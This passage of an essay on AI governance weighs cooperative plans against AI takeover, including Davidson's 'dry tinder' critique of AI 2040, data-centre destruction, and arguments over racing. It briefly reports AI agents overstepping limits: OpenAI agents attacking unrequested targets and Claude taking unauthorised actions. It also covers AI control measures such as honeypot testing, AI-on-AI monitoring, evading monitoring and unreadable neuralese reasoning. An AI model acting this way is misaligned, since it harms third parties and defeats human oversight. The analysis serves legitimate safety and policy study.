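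The same goes for governments that change hands. A president who was willing to follow *AI 2040* couldn't assume that a successor would be. Estlund imagines a society that ought to build certain institutions and comply with them, but that won't comply even if it builds them. He suggests that such a society arguably shouldn't build them. Similarly, a doctor who knows that her patient is likely to abandon a demanding treatment halfway may do better to prescribe a gentler one.

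### The ideal as a benchmark

A description of full cooperation could still be a useful benchmark, even to people who are sure it will never happen. But Sen points out that we can compare the heights of two mountains without knowing which mountain is the tallest in the world. This suggests that the benchmark isn't necessary, since officials can tell which of two policies is safer without knowing the safest possible policy.

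Some comparisons do depend on an ideal. Barrett's example is a Charlie Chaplin look-alike contest, where a judge who had never seen Chaplin would not know how to rank the contestants. The question is whether comparing options by justice, or safety, is more like comparing people by height or by resemblance to Chaplin.

Barrett argues that the ideal is redundant because we can compare policies without it, much as we can compare two heights without reference to a maximum. Suppose an analyst's ideal is a world with no risk of AI takeover, and she ranks policies by how far they fall short of it. She must have chosen that ideal because she wants to avoid a takeover, so she could have compared the policies by their risk of takeover from the start. Measuring the distance doesn't require the ideal either, since the distance between a 10 per cent risk and no risk is just the 10 per cent risk itself.

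The ideal would not be redundant if the best value lay somewhere in the middle of a scale and options were judged by their distance from it. Barrett says he has never come across a plausible principle of justice that works this way. The ideal is also redundant for comparing paces of AI development, even though developers can go too fast to make their systems safe, or so slowly that people die of diseases AI could have cured. An analyst can find the best pace only by estimating the total harm at each pace, and those estimates already let her compare any two.

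Barrett accepts that thinking about an ideal sometimes helps people make comparisons. But he doesn't think ideals are special in this respect, because people can learn as much by thinking about a dystopia, a historical society or a science-fiction story.

Defenders of a benchmark can accept all of this and still worry about people who compare only the available options. A planner who spends years trying to reduce the risk of takeover from 20 per cent to 15 may forget that 15 is appalling. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research has admitted to something like this. In a 2023 talk, he described how an imaginary company called Magma might try to align very powerful AI if it had to do so soon. If Magma doesn't use its AI, other developers' systems may cause a catastrophe, but if it uses its AI too freely, the AI may seize power. Shlegeris suggested, among other things, that Magma use AIs to help evaluate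 other AIs, and that it test its models by giving them fake opportunities to do something catastrophic.

When he published the transcript, he added that his attitude in the talk now seemed "way too blasé". He thought that if companies followed such a plan and deployed transformative AI within ten years, there was roughly a 10 to 20 per cent chance of a takeover. He had lost sight of how terrible that was, partly because his own estimate had once been much higher and partly because he spent much of his time arguing with people whose estimates were higher still. Talking to Greenblatt and Beth Barnes, who was working on safety standards for AI companies, had helped him see the mistake.

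Shlegeris still thought the same one of Magma's options was best, and that the plan was worth preparing because companies would probably do something riskier without it. But he changed his mind about which other options people should look for. He now thought it plausible that they should aim for enough coordination to bring the risk down to about 1 per cent, instead of settling for about 10. Companies might, for example, take a decade to automate research and development instead of a year, and produce much stronger arguments that their systems were safe. Sen's argument is about comparing options already on the list, so it doesn't cover the search for new ones.

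A critic could reply that Shlegeris needed only ordinary standards, not an ideal. He said the risk was unacceptable from any common-sense perspective, and few people would call a world with a 1 per cent chance of takeover ideal. But his experience also counts against treating a dystopia as an equally good benchmark, because comparing his plan with near-certain doom had helped make a 10 to 20 per cent risk feel low. His account of his own thinking is weak evidence about the whole field, though many people in AI safety regularly work with similar numbers.

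Estlund gives another reason to keep the benchmark in mind. He thinks understanding justice is valuable even if it has no practical use, because it is part of being properly concerned about injustice. An engineer who knows her company's plan is unacceptable may do the same work as a colleague who thinks it is fine, but her attitude to the work is more accurate. The benchmark also applies to cooperative plans, and Kokotajlo applies it to his own Plan A when he compares the plan to Russian roulette.

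### Changing the odds or lowering the risk

A benchmark can show that every plan on offer is too dangerous, but it won't tell a researcher where her year would do the most good. For that she needs the total risk, which is the sum, over all the plans, of each plan's probability multiplied by the takeover risk under it:

*R* = *p*A*r*A + *p*B*r*B + *p*C*r*C + *p*D*r*D + *p*E*r*E

She can lower *R* by making a safer plan more likely or by making a likely plan safer. Greenblatt puts takeover risk at 7 per cent under Plan A (strong cooperation) and 75 per cent under Plan E (almost no effort). If risk rises as political will falls, the risk under Plan D (a small safety team with little support) is *d* per cent, where *d* lies between 7 and 75. The probability of Plan D is *P* per cent.

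Moving one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A lowers the total risk by (*d* − 7)/100 points. If *d* is 50, the reduction is 0.43 points, and it can't be more than 0.68. Lowering the risk within Plan D by *x* points lowers the total risk by *Px*/100 points. The two changes lower the total risk by the same amount when *x* is (*d* − 7)/*P*. The table gives this break-even value of *x* for several values of *d* and *P*.

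| Risk under Plan D | Plan D has a 10% chance | Plan D has a 25% chance | Plan D has a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.3 points | 0.9 points | 0.5 points |
| 50% | 4.3 points | 1.7 points | 0.9 points |
| 75% (upper limit) | 6.8 points | 2.7 points | 1.4 points |

For example, if Plan D has a 25 per cent chance of happening and carries a 50 per cent risk, moving one percentage point of that chance to Plan A does as much good as cutting Plan D's risk from 50 to about 48.3 per cent.

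The risk under Plan D seems to make a large difference here, but much of that difference disappears if safety work removes a proportion of the risk instead of a fixed number of points. With a 25 per cent chance of Plan D, the break-even reduction is about 3.1 per cent of the risk if *d* is 30, and about 3.6 per cent if *d* is 75. If Plan D is more dangerous, escaping it is more valuable, but there is also more risk for safety work to remove. Two people who disagree sharply about how dangerous Plan D is could therefore still agree about how to divide their effort. They would find it harder to agree if one thought Plan D had a 10 per cent chance and the other a 50 per cent chance, because the break-even reduction is five times as large for the first person.

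The break-even point also depends on the risk under Plan A. If a campaign produces only an attempt at a deal, which might collapse, Lifland's median of 28 per cent for the plan in *AI 2040* is a better figure than Greenblatt's 7 per cent. With *d* at 50 and *P* at 25, the break-even point then falls from 1.7 points to 0.9, so work within Plan D needs to achieve only about half as much to be the better choice.

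Campaigns can also make a worse plan more likely. Suppose a campaign moves one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A, but also annoys some company leaders enough to move half a point from Plan D to Plan E. If *d* is 50, the first shift lowers the total risk by 0.43 points and the second raises it by 0.125, for a net reduction of about 0.3 points.

The break-even formula doesn't include the current chance of Plan A. A low chance is therefore a reason not to campaign for the plan only if it also shows that the chance is hard to raise.

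The most important input that the formula leaves out is therefore tractability, or how much a given effort would achieve. Suppose ten researchers could spend a year developing methods for a small safety team and cut the risk under Plan D from 50 to 49.5 per cent. If Plan D has a 25 per cent chance of happening, they would lower the total risk by 0.125 percentage points. To match that, ten people working on a deal would have to shift about 0.29 percentage points of probability from Plan D to Plan A, which is about a 1 in 340 chance of bringing about Plan A instead of Plan D.

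Nobody has measured either effect, and each is hard to estimate for a different reason. A technique for Plan D may work in a laboratory but achieve nothing in practice because a company with little interest in safety won't give it the computing power it needs. Researchers can at least try it on current models and ask the companies' engineers whether they would use it. Work on a deal may have no visible effect for years and then matter enormously in a crisis, so a long period without results is weak evidence that the work is useless. Its supporters should still be able to say which officials would use it in a crisis and whether those officials have heard of it.

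## Is part of a cooperative plan better than none?

The calculations in the last section cover only two outcomes, a full deal or no deal. Campaigners are more likely to win part of one. Washington and Beijing might agree to limit training but refuse to publish any research, or they might sign everything in *AI 2040* and abandon it after four years. In a comment that Zvi Mowshowitz collected, Greenblatt calls the plan "reasonably robust to partial or lower-quality implementation", because verification and strong transparency would achieve a lot by themselves and a poor version could be improved over time.

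He may be right about this plan, but the same isn't true of plans in general. Economists have known since 1956 that when one part of an ideal arrangement is missing, carrying out the rest can make matters worse.

### The theorem of second best

In *The General Theory of Second Best*, Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster imagined a planner who wants to get as much value as possible from an economy's limited resources. The best outcome has to meet a set of conditions. For any two goods, the rate at which people would swap one for the other has to match the rate at which producers can make one instead of the other. If people would give up two loaves of bread for a bottle of wine, and producers can make another bottle by baking one fewer loaf, the planner can do better by producing more wine.

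Lipsey and Lancaster then added a constraint that makes one of the conditions impossible to meet. Perhaps a monopolist keeps the price of wine at twice its cost and nobody can stop him. It seems natural to meet all the other conditions anyway, but they proved that this is generally a mistake. Let *U*i be the value of a little more of good *i*, and *C*i its cost in resources. Without the constraint, the best outcome has *U*i/*U*n = *C*i/*C*n for every good *i*, where good *n* is a yardstick. With the constraint, the condition becomes:

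*U*i/*U*n = (*λC*i + *μG*i)/(*λC*n + *μG*n)

Here *G*i is the effect of a little more of good *i* on the constraint, *λ* is the value of slightly relaxing the resource limit, and *μ* is the value of slightly relaxing the constraint. If the constraint matters, the old condition still holds only where the goods don't affect the constraint, or where their effects on it are in the same proportion as their costs. Once wine is overpriced, the planner has to judge bread and cheese partly by how they affect the market for wine.

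For example, suppose a monopoly owns a polluting factory. It produces less than competing firms would, which is bad for customers but keeps the pollution down. If the government can't tax the pollution, breaking up the monopoly may do more harm than good, even though competition is part of the ideal.

Barrett has a simpler example. Someone whose favourite drink is gin and tonic may like rum and Coke second best, although it contains neither gin nor tonic. She may think a mixture of gin and Coke, or of rum and tonic, is worse, although each has one of the right ingredients. If the bar has no gin and she orders rum, choosing tonic instead of Coke brings her drink closer to the ideal but makes it worse.

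The theorem shows only that a step in the ideal plan may not be worth taking when other parts are missing. It doesn't show that partial steps are usually bad. For example, someone who likes ice in every drink should still ask for ice when there is no gin. Whether a partial step helps depends on how it interacts with whatever is missing, so campaigners have to work that out case by case.

### Reforms that interfere with each other

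Barrett describes two ways in which reforms can interact badly, which he calls combinatorial and transitional complexity. In combinatorial complexity, each of two reforms would be an improvement alone, but together they make things worse. Some people think this is true of more generous welfare and more open borders, because they expect large-scale immigration to bankrupt the welfare system. In transitional complexity, two reforms would be good together, but carrying out one makes the other harder to achieve. Even if a country could afford both policies, opening its borders first might turn voters against welfare.

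In AI policy, part of a cooperative plan could plausibly be better or worse than none. Spreading computer chips across many countries makes it harder for one company or government to dominate everyone else, and publishing AI research lets outsiders check whether it is safe. But if governments do both without limiting how people use the chips, many more groups will have everything they need to start an intelligence explosion.

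American export controls may be an example of transitional complexity. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the United States should either enforce its controls on chip sales to China or repeal them, because weak enforcement leads to smuggling. With enough smuggling, even the Chinese government may not know where all the chips in China are. If both countries later wanted a deal, China could not prove that it had declared all its chips, and the United States would suspect a secret project. Weakly enforced controls could therefore be worse for a future agreement than strict controls or none.

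Kokotajlo and his co-authors designed *AI 2040* with this kind of problem in mind. He sums up the plan in four principles: slow down, publish research, spread AI widely, and make the progress reversible. The plan includes the fourth because computing power would accumulate during the slowdown, so the race would resume much faster if the deal broke down. A government that adopted only the first three principles might therefore be less safe than if it had adopted none.

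### Dry tinder

Tom Davidson, who studies intelligence explosions, doubts that the fourth principle would work. In *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (Forethought, July 2026), he compares the deal to people who stop a fire at the gates of their city and then build huge structures out of dry tinder to help them study and guide the fire. If they lose control of it, the city will burn much faster than it would have before.

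The potential fuel for a sudden jump in AI progress is mostly computing power. From about 2030, the deal holds back software and lets AI improve mainly by using more chips. According to one of the scenario's supplements, the world's stock of computing power grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude (powers of ten) a year from 2030 to 2033. Over three years, that is 2.1 orders of magnitude, or roughly a 100-fold increase. One more year at that rate and six at about 0.2 add another 1.9, which is nearly another 100-fold.

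The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. A 100-fold increase is two tenfold steps, and a 10,000-fold increase is four. The table shows what this would do to an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030.

| When the deal collapses | Growth in computing power | Speed-up | Length of the explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
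| Start of 2033 | 100-fold | 5 × 5 = 25 | About 15 days |
| 2040 | 10,000-fold | 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 | About 14 hours |

Banned algorithms would add to the danger. Companies could keep inventing algorithms as long as they published them, and governments would ban the ones they judged too dangerous to use. Anyone who broke the deal could start using all the banned ones at once. The number of companies and countries with enough chips to cause an intelligence explosion would also grow through the 2030s.

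Davidson concludes that the pause would be unstable, because a single secret project might reach superintelligence within a week, and a government that feared this would be tempted to go first. Davidson also concludes that if the deal broke down, the resulting race would be more dangerous than the one it had postponed.

A reader of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* on LessWrong objects that some research steps, such as an experiment that runs for a week, take the same time however many chips are available. Suppose that 5 per cent of the original year, or about 18 days, cannot be shortened. The explosion would then take about 32 days instead of 15 in 2033, and about 19 days instead of 14 hours in 2040. The extra days could give inspectors time to notice. But humans could hardly supervise a year's progress in 19 days, so the objection weakens Davidson's argument without refuting it.

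### Destroying the data centres

Under *AI 2040*, if the deal collapsed, each side would destroy the data centres that the other had built since signing it. *AI 2040* calls this mutually assured compute destruction. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) had earlier proposed a related idea, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states deter one another's bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them. Their proposal relies on data centres already being fairly easy to sabotage, whereas in *AI 2040* the two governments deliberately make their data centres easy for each other to destroy.

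Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours about two ways to let the United States and China disable each other's chips, and he would use both. Engineers could design American chips to stop working unless they regularly received a coded message from China, and Chinese chips to depend on messages from the United States. Because politicians may suspect that someone could hack such a system, each country would also build its new data centres abroad, where the other could seize them. The United States might build in Mongolia and China in Canada, for example. The staff would probably destroy the chips first to stop the other country from getting them, which would achieve the same result. Seizing a data centre abroad would be much less likely to start a world war than firing missiles at data centres outside Washington.

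The host countries would have to agree. Kokotajlo isn't committed to Canada, and he thinks a country like Mongolia might welcome the influence it would gain from hosting the world's most important machines. He expects difficult negotiations over who would have the power to destroy what, and accepts that they could fail.

Davidson sees further problems even if every government agrees. Inspectors might notice a violation too late, especially if an intelligence explosion takes only days. The country that broke the deal could keep copying its newest models and methods out of its data centres, so that it would still be ahead after losing the buildings. It could also set millions of expert-level AIs to look for weaknesses in the monitoring. Davidson suggests training AIs everywhere to refuse this work, though he admits that people need to study the weaknesses to fix them.

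To address late detection, Kokotajlo proposes that the data centres publish records of their research as it happens. Rival companies and foreign governments could then raise the alarm much sooner than auditors who visited once a month. This would work well if a country broke the rules openly, but poorly if it had learned to falsify the records.

A quick warning is useful only if the other side can act on it. A country planning to break the deal might secretly disable the shutdown mechanism in its chips and then fly in troops to defend its data centres. Davidson would therefore ban countries from keeping forces near their own data centres. A third power would make the deal harder to enforce. If Europe caught up and put some of its data centres within America's reach and others within China's, the United States couldn't destroy them all without China's help. It would then depend on its main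 rival for its security, and China and Europe might break the deal together.

Davidson worries most that a government could destroy the data centres but would choose not to. Under nuclear deterrence, the United States doesn't attack Russia because Russia would strike back. By the same logic, China wouldn't destroy American data centres because it would lose its own. But the deal depends on China attacking them if the United States breaks the rules.

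The economic cost would be enormous. Destroying data centres wouldn't be enough, because a country with chip factories and billions of robots could quickly rebuild them. The plan therefore confines new factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy, to zones that the rival could also destroy. Davidson points out that Nvidia successfully lobbied Washington to remove export controls on its chips, and he expects far stronger resistance to destroying most of the economy.

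China would also fall further behind. Each country keeps some older chips in storage, roughly in proportion to what it had before the deal, and these would survive. That would leave China with about a tenth of America's computing power, down from more than half under the deal. To accept this, China's leaders would have to be sure that the alternative was an unacceptable risk of AI takeover, and they could later change their minds.

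As a possible fix, Davidson suggests programming highly reliable AI systems to bomb the data centres after a violation without waiting for human approval, which would make the threat more credible. But a false alarm could then destroy much of the world's economy, and governments would have to trust AI systems with a military decision, perhaps years before researchers knew how to make them trustworthy.

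### The reply from the *AI 2040* authors

*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* lists Davidson among the team's constructive critics, and Kokotajlo discussed Davidson's argument at length with 80,000 Hours.

Kokotajlo agrees that destroying the data centres would cause huge losses, but he thinks it should, because governments would otherwise threaten to do it over tariffs. He wants them to do it only to prevent something worse, and to handle smaller disputes through ordinary diplomacy.

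He also describes how the threat might fail. Several years into the deal, a new American president strongly favours AI, and researchers have made real progress on alignment. American companies say they can now build superintelligence safely. Other governments doubt this, but not enough to wreck their own economies over it, so the United States goes ahead. Kokotajlo thinks this would still be much better than the present course. The world would have had several more years to study the problem, and if foreign governments had decided not to act, the danger would presumably be fairly low.

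The last step of his reply is the weakest. A government may hold back because it thinks the danger is low, but it may also hold back because acting would cost its economy so much. That cost rises as AI becomes a larger part of the economy, so governments will tolerate more risk before they act. The threat would therefore be least credible in the late 2030s, when the explosion it was supposed to prevent would be fastest.

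### Limiting chips first

Davidson proposes a different deal, in which governments would ban new data centres and chip factories but let AI improve slowly through better software. If the deal collapsed, companies could start building again, but construction takes time, so AI progress would not suddenly speed up. Kokotajlo calls this a very reasonable alternative and says he would be very happy with it. He still prefers his own version, for reasons that Davidson partly accepts.

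Bigger models are probably a safer way to make progress than new kinds of model. Many current AIs reason in ordinary language that people can read, but it may be more efficient for them to reason in neuralese, long strings of numbers that humans can't follow. A developer with plenty of chips can avoid neuralese without a long delay. If a safe method needs ten times as much computing power, and the supply grows tenfold in a year or two, the developer loses only that year or two. Without new chips, the same method would make everything ten times slower.

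Software also spreads more easily than hardware, since a secret project could steal a better algorithm but not a data centre. Davidson thinks it would help to improve security and to favour algorithms that work well only on very large clusters or specially designed chips.

He isn't sure which approach is safer, but he would start by limiting chips because that is easier to reverse. If neuralese turned out to be too hard to align, governments could allow more data centres. If they had allowed more data centres first and then found that nobody could reliably monitor or destroy them, they would have to persuade the owners to give up extremely valuable property.

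Kokotajlo also appeals to reversibility but draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that a government can blow up a data centre but can't make people forget an algorithm. Both points are correct, because chips are physically easy to destroy but politically hard to give up. A government that cared only about keeping its options open would let neither chips nor algorithms advance until it knew whether the safeguards worked, which is close to what the MIRI treaty would do. It would then face the usual objections to a long halt.

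Davidson also worries that the deal in *AI 2040* would put China in a much better position to win a later race, because it would publish algorithms and give China a larger share of the world's chips. Destroying the new data centres would restore America's advantage in chips but not its lead in algorithms. Davidson thinks a Chinese victory would probably produce a single global dictator. Even so, he expects the deal to reduce the risk of AI takeover by much more than it increases this danger, and he remains sympathetic to the plan.

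### How likely a collapse can a deal survive?

A deal that might collapse can still be worth making. Let *q* be the probability that it collapses. Let *r*H be the takeover risk if it holds, *r*C the risk if it collapses, and *r*N the risk if there is never a deal. The deal lowers the overall risk only if:

(1 − *q*)*r*H + *qr*C < *r*N

If a collapse is worse than no deal, this means *q* must be below (*r*N − *r*H)/(*r*C − *r*H). Davidson contrasts a pessimist, who thinks the default path is 99 per cent likely to end in disaster, with an optimist, who puts the figure at 10 per cent. The table adds someone in between. All the other risks are invented for illustration.

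| | Risk with no deal | Risk if the deal holds | Risk if it collapses | Overall risk if *q* is 30% | Highest acceptable *q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 99% | 40% | 99.5% | 58% | 99% |
| In between | 50% | 20% | 70% | 35% | 60% |
| Optimist | 10% | 5% | 40% | 15.5% | 14% |

The pessimist should take almost any deal, because a faster explosion can hardly make things worse. The optimist should be much more careful, because a deal with a 30 per cent chance of collapse would raise her estimate of the risk from 10 to 15.5 per cent.

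The risk also depends on why she is optimistic. Davidson has in mind someone who expects no intelligence explosion by default because there aren't enough chips for one. The deal would supply the missing chips, so its collapse could cause an explosion that otherwise wouldn't have happened. Someone who is optimistic because experiments take time has less to fear, since more chips wouldn't remove that delay.

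For a deal lasting eleven years, as in *AI 2040*, a 14 per cent chance of collapse works out at about 1.4 per cent a year, which is a demanding standard. The arms control agreements that Alexander cites in Astral Codex Ten lasted for such different lengths of time that they can't show whether an AI deal would meet it. The timing of a collapse also matters, because much less would have built up to fuel a race after two years than after ten.

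Kokotajlo would dispute the column for collapse. He thinks a failed deal would leave the world no worse off than if nobody had tried, because researchers would have learned more about alignment, more people would be alert to the danger, and governments would probably destroy the new chips. If he is right, *r*C is no higher than *r*N, and the deal is worth making however likely it is to collapse, as long as it has some chance of holding and lowering the risk.

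His case depends heavily on destroying the chips. Suppose this would bring the optimist's risk after a collapse back to 10 per cent, but governments have only an even chance of managing it. Her risk after a collapse is then 25 per cent on average, and she can accept a 25 per cent chance of collapse instead of 14. If governments have an 80 per cent chance of destroying the chips, she can accept about 45 per cent. Destroying them makes almost no difference to the pessimist, who would support the deal anyway.

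The estimates that some *AI 2040* authors gave are all far from the optimist's, which helps explain why *AI 2040* can take Davidson's argument seriously and still recommend the deal.

The same method can compare two deals. For the person in between, suppose that Davidson's alternative carries a 30 per cent risk if it holds, because the AIs are harder to understand, but only a 55 per cent risk if it collapses. Davidson's version is then safer than *AI 2040* only if the chance of collapse is above 40 per cent. Someone should therefore worry more about neuralese if they expect deals to last, and more about chips if they expect them to fail.

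### Which parts help by themselves

Some measures are useful whatever rivals do. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, says he can't tell whether superintelligence is close, so he supports work that would be worthwhile either way, such as secure hardware, better cryptography and defences against pandemics. Mowshowitz agrees that this work is good but thinks it would be far from enough if superintelligence arrived.

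Most proposals for slowing AI down or making it safer depend more on what others do. The table sorts the common ones and splits three of them because each name covers measures with different effects.

| Proposal | If the main rivals don't join | If they do |
|---|---|---|
| Security against theft | Helps: protects a careful developer's lead | Helps: keeps models from anyone outside the deal |
| Transparency about safety | Helps: exposes dangerous practices | Helps: also reassures rivals |
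| Transparency about all training methods | Mixed: outsiders can check them, but rivals catch up | Helps if limits on using the methods hold |
| Brief or partial slowdown in one country | Helps a little, while the lead lasts | Helps: shows that the country is serious |
| Long pause in one country | May only hand the lead to others | Helps: becomes a shared pause |
| Cap on how developers use chips | Slows only the country that adopts it | Helps while it lasts, but leaves the chips for a later race |
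| Cap on building new chips and data centres | Rivals keep building | Helps, and leaves less to race with |
| Verification research | Little immediate benefit and little harm | Essential |

Security against theft is the clearest example of a measure that helps at every level of compliance, but it also affects how much companies give up by being transparent. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he assumes Chinese intelligence services have deeply penetrated the American AI companies, so publishing training methods would give away less than it seems to. If the companies became secure, publishing would give away much more. They could still publish their methods and guard the trained models, but they would have to decide which secrets to protect.

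Governments can get some transparency without helping rivals much. For example, they can protect whistleblowers and make companies publish the values and rules they train their models to follow. Citizens would benefit from knowing about a hidden political bias in a widely used AI even if China published nothing. Publishing a detailed recipe for training a better model is riskier, because a reckless developer can use it too.

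One country could slow AI progress without pausing it completely. Kokotajlo guesses that leading American companies use about half of their computing power for research and training. He suggests requiring them to use 80 per cent to serve customers and 20 per cent for research. He thinks this might slow progress by 25 to 50 per cent, and that officials could enforce it easily because they would only need to know roughly what each data centre was doing. These are rough guesses, and he says he hasn't worked the idea out in detail. But the rule would do some good even without a deal, and customers would pay slightly less for AI. A complete American pause without a deal would be much riskier, since Chinese companies could catch up within months.

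Caps on computing power depend more on others joining, and once others have joined, how a cap can fail depends on what it limits. If governments limit only the use of chips, a new president can lift the limit and companies can start racing with the full stock the next day. If governments limit the number of chips, lifting the cap only lets companies start building more. A cap on use is probably easier to negotiate, because people can keep using the chips for other things, but it needs a safeguard like the one in *AI 2040* far more than a cap on building does.

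Verification research does little by itself, but it is cheap and makes several other measures less dependent on full cooperation. Kokotajlo estimates that developing and making the first monitoring equipment would cost less than ten billion dollars. A device that doesn't yet exist could be especially useful for a partial deal. Chinese auditors would bring a sealed machine containing their own AIs to an American data centre. The AIs would examine everything happening there and report only whether anyone was breaking the rules. The auditors would then destroy the machine to prevent it from leaking secrets. American auditors would do the same in China. If engineers could make this work, each government could check that the other was keeping to a limit, even if both refused to publish their research.

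## What should willing actors do when others do not comply?

If inspectors find that rivals aren't keeping to a limit, a company that would gladly accept a shared limit still has to decide what to do. It could keep to the limit alone, do extra to make up for the others, or keep racing until they change their minds.

An ideal can help gauge what is permissible when others do not comply. If everyone complied with a fair plan, each developer would do a share of the safety work and give up some progress. Philosophers disagree about whether a willing developer still owes that share, or owes more or less, once others have refused theirs.

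### Fair shares and slack

Liam Murphy argues in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000) that morality can't demand a larger sacrifice from people just because others are shirking. He is writing about beneficence, the duty to help other people, which he sees as a project that everyone shares. In his view, people may do more than their share, but morality doesn't require it.

Suppose five developers of equal size each ought to spend 10 per cent of their computing power on safety research and publish the results, but two refuse. On Murphy's view, the other three are still obliged to spend only 10 per cent each, and the world gets three-fifths of the research it needed. On the opposing view, they have to make up the shortfall by spending nearly 17 per cent each.

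The usual argument for taking up the slack starts from a rescue in which two children are drowning in a pond, two adults could each easily save one, and one adult walks away. Hardly anyone thinks the other adult may save one child and go home. Murphy replied that doing so would show appalling indifference, but he didn't accept that this proved a duty to do more than one's share. Anja Karnein, in *Putting Fairness in Its Place* (2014), treats the unfairness as a matter between the two adults. The one who stayed has a complaint against the one who left, but the child shouldn't suffer for it. A government could apply the same idea to AI by charging developers that do no safety research and paying those that do extra.

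Karnein's argument gets stronger as the stakes rise, and few stakes are higher than an AI takeover. But willing developers can make up for others' failures only where one contribution can replace another. Published research meets this condition because everyone can use it, whoever paid for it. If two of the five developers refuse to pause for three months, however, the other three can't make up for it by pausing for five months, because the two will get further ahead.

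Murphy's view has the odd consequence that a company pausing alone can owe a much shorter pause than it would if every developer paused, because he limits how much people have to sacrifice, whatever the action. Suppose a three-month pause by every developer would cost each company $1 billion, with none losing customers to a rival, while a company that paused alone for three months would lose $6 billion. If the losses build up evenly, the lone company reaches its $1 billion limit after about two weeks, and Murphy's view doesn't require it to pause any longer.

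Both views fit a frontier developer rather badly, though, because they are about bystanders who can help, like the adults at the pond. A company that trains a system it might lose control of is helping to create the danger, and other people's recklessness is normally a poor excuse for that. A drunk driver is still at fault when half the other drivers are drunk too. To justify continuing, a developer needs to show that its own presence makes things safer.

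### Duties that depend on assurance

Thomas Hobbes and John Rawls give a different reason for doing less when others don't comply. In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes argues that people must always want peace, but must act peacefully only when it is safe. Someone who kept his promises where nobody else did would "make himself a prey to others". Rawls thought people have a natural duty to comply with existing just institutions. Where there are none, they have a duty to help establish them, as long as the burden on them isn't too great.

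On this view, as in an assurance game, a developer has no duty to pause while it has good reason to think its rivals will race, but it still has other duties. Hobbes thought people must seek peace as long as they had any hope of getting it, and must keep a bargain once the other party had kept his side. A developer would therefore have to find out whether its rivals were willing to hold back, let outsiders check its own conduct, and support laws that would bind everyone. It couldn't lobby against those laws and then cite their absence as its reason for racing.

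Hobbes's excuse also applies only when complying would put an actor in real danger from others. A company that could delay for a month without losing its place in the race can't use that excuse.

### Would someone less careful lead?

Developers that say they take the risks seriously usually defend going on by arguing that, if they stopped, someone less careful would lead. Written out, the argument needs five premises:

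1. If we stop, another developer will take the lead.
2. That developer is less careful than we are.
3. A careful leader makes a catastrophe less likely.
4. Our taking part doesn't speed up the race enough to cancel this benefit.
5. If we get ahead, we will spend our lead on safety.

A commenter on the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) gives illustrative numbers for the argument against stopping alone. If things have about an 80 per cent chance of going right when Anthropic moves quickly, but only about 60 per cent when anyone else does, a good outcome becomes less likely if Anthropic alone stops.

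But a company that stays in the race may not lead it. On those numbers, the risk is 20 per cent if the careful company leads and 40 per cent if someone else does. With an even chance of leading, the company lowers the risk from 40 to 30 per cent by staying in, so the argument for staying holds unless the extra competition adds more than 10 percentage points of risk. If the rival is nearly as careful, with a risk of 25 per cent, and the company has a 40 per cent chance of leading, staying in lowers the risk by only 2 points, and even a slightly faster race could cancel that reduction.

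It therefore matters a great deal which rival would take the lead and how much less careful that rival would be. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects stopping partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". That is a reason for American companies not to stop together, but a much weaker reason for one of them to continue, because if Anthropic stopped, the lead would most likely pass to another American company. In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei says that these companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

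The evidence that Anthropic is much more careful than its American rivals is mixed. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) describes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack, but adds that similar, less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits that developers would commit not to cross until they can understand and monitor AI better. OpenAI may not keep to such limits, but a company whose chief scientist proposes them is hardly the reckless competitor on which the argument depends.

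Amodei concedes that an extra competitor speeds up the race, writing that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He accepts this acceleration because he believes in a "race to the top", in which a successful company pressures others into copying its safety practices. For example, he asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done so, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

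Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this mechanism but objects that Anthropic draws its rivals towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices. The better practices don't make up for that if even the best are still woefully inadequate. He also notes Amodei's admission that the race to the top still has some effect, though a weaker one, when a company isn't in the lead. If that is right, a careful company could stay slightly behind the frontier and keep part of its influence while speeding up AI development less.

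Anthropic is helping to set the pace of AI progress, though nobody can observe how fast AI would have progressed without it. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports an estimate by the evaluation organisation METR that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guesses that AI itself accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Rivals might have found the same methods soon afterwards, in which case Anthropic has contributed less to the overall speed than the figure suggests.

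The promise to spend a lead on safety raises the problem of Professor Procrastinate again, but here we have some conduct to judge it by. After Claude took unauthorised actions, Anthropic paused some training and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Each team had to meet security criteria before it could go back. Amodei says that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission, while Mowshowitz thinks it sometimes does the right thing when that requires a sacrifice and sometimes doesn't. This is better than a bare promise, but still far short of what Plan C requires of a responsible leader.

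Even if all five premises are true, they are only an argument against stopping. A company can slow down by several weeks without losing its lead, so the argument can't justify going as fast as possible. The argument also depends on what rivals are doing, and companies have written this condition into their safety policies.

### How company rules treat a rival's conduct

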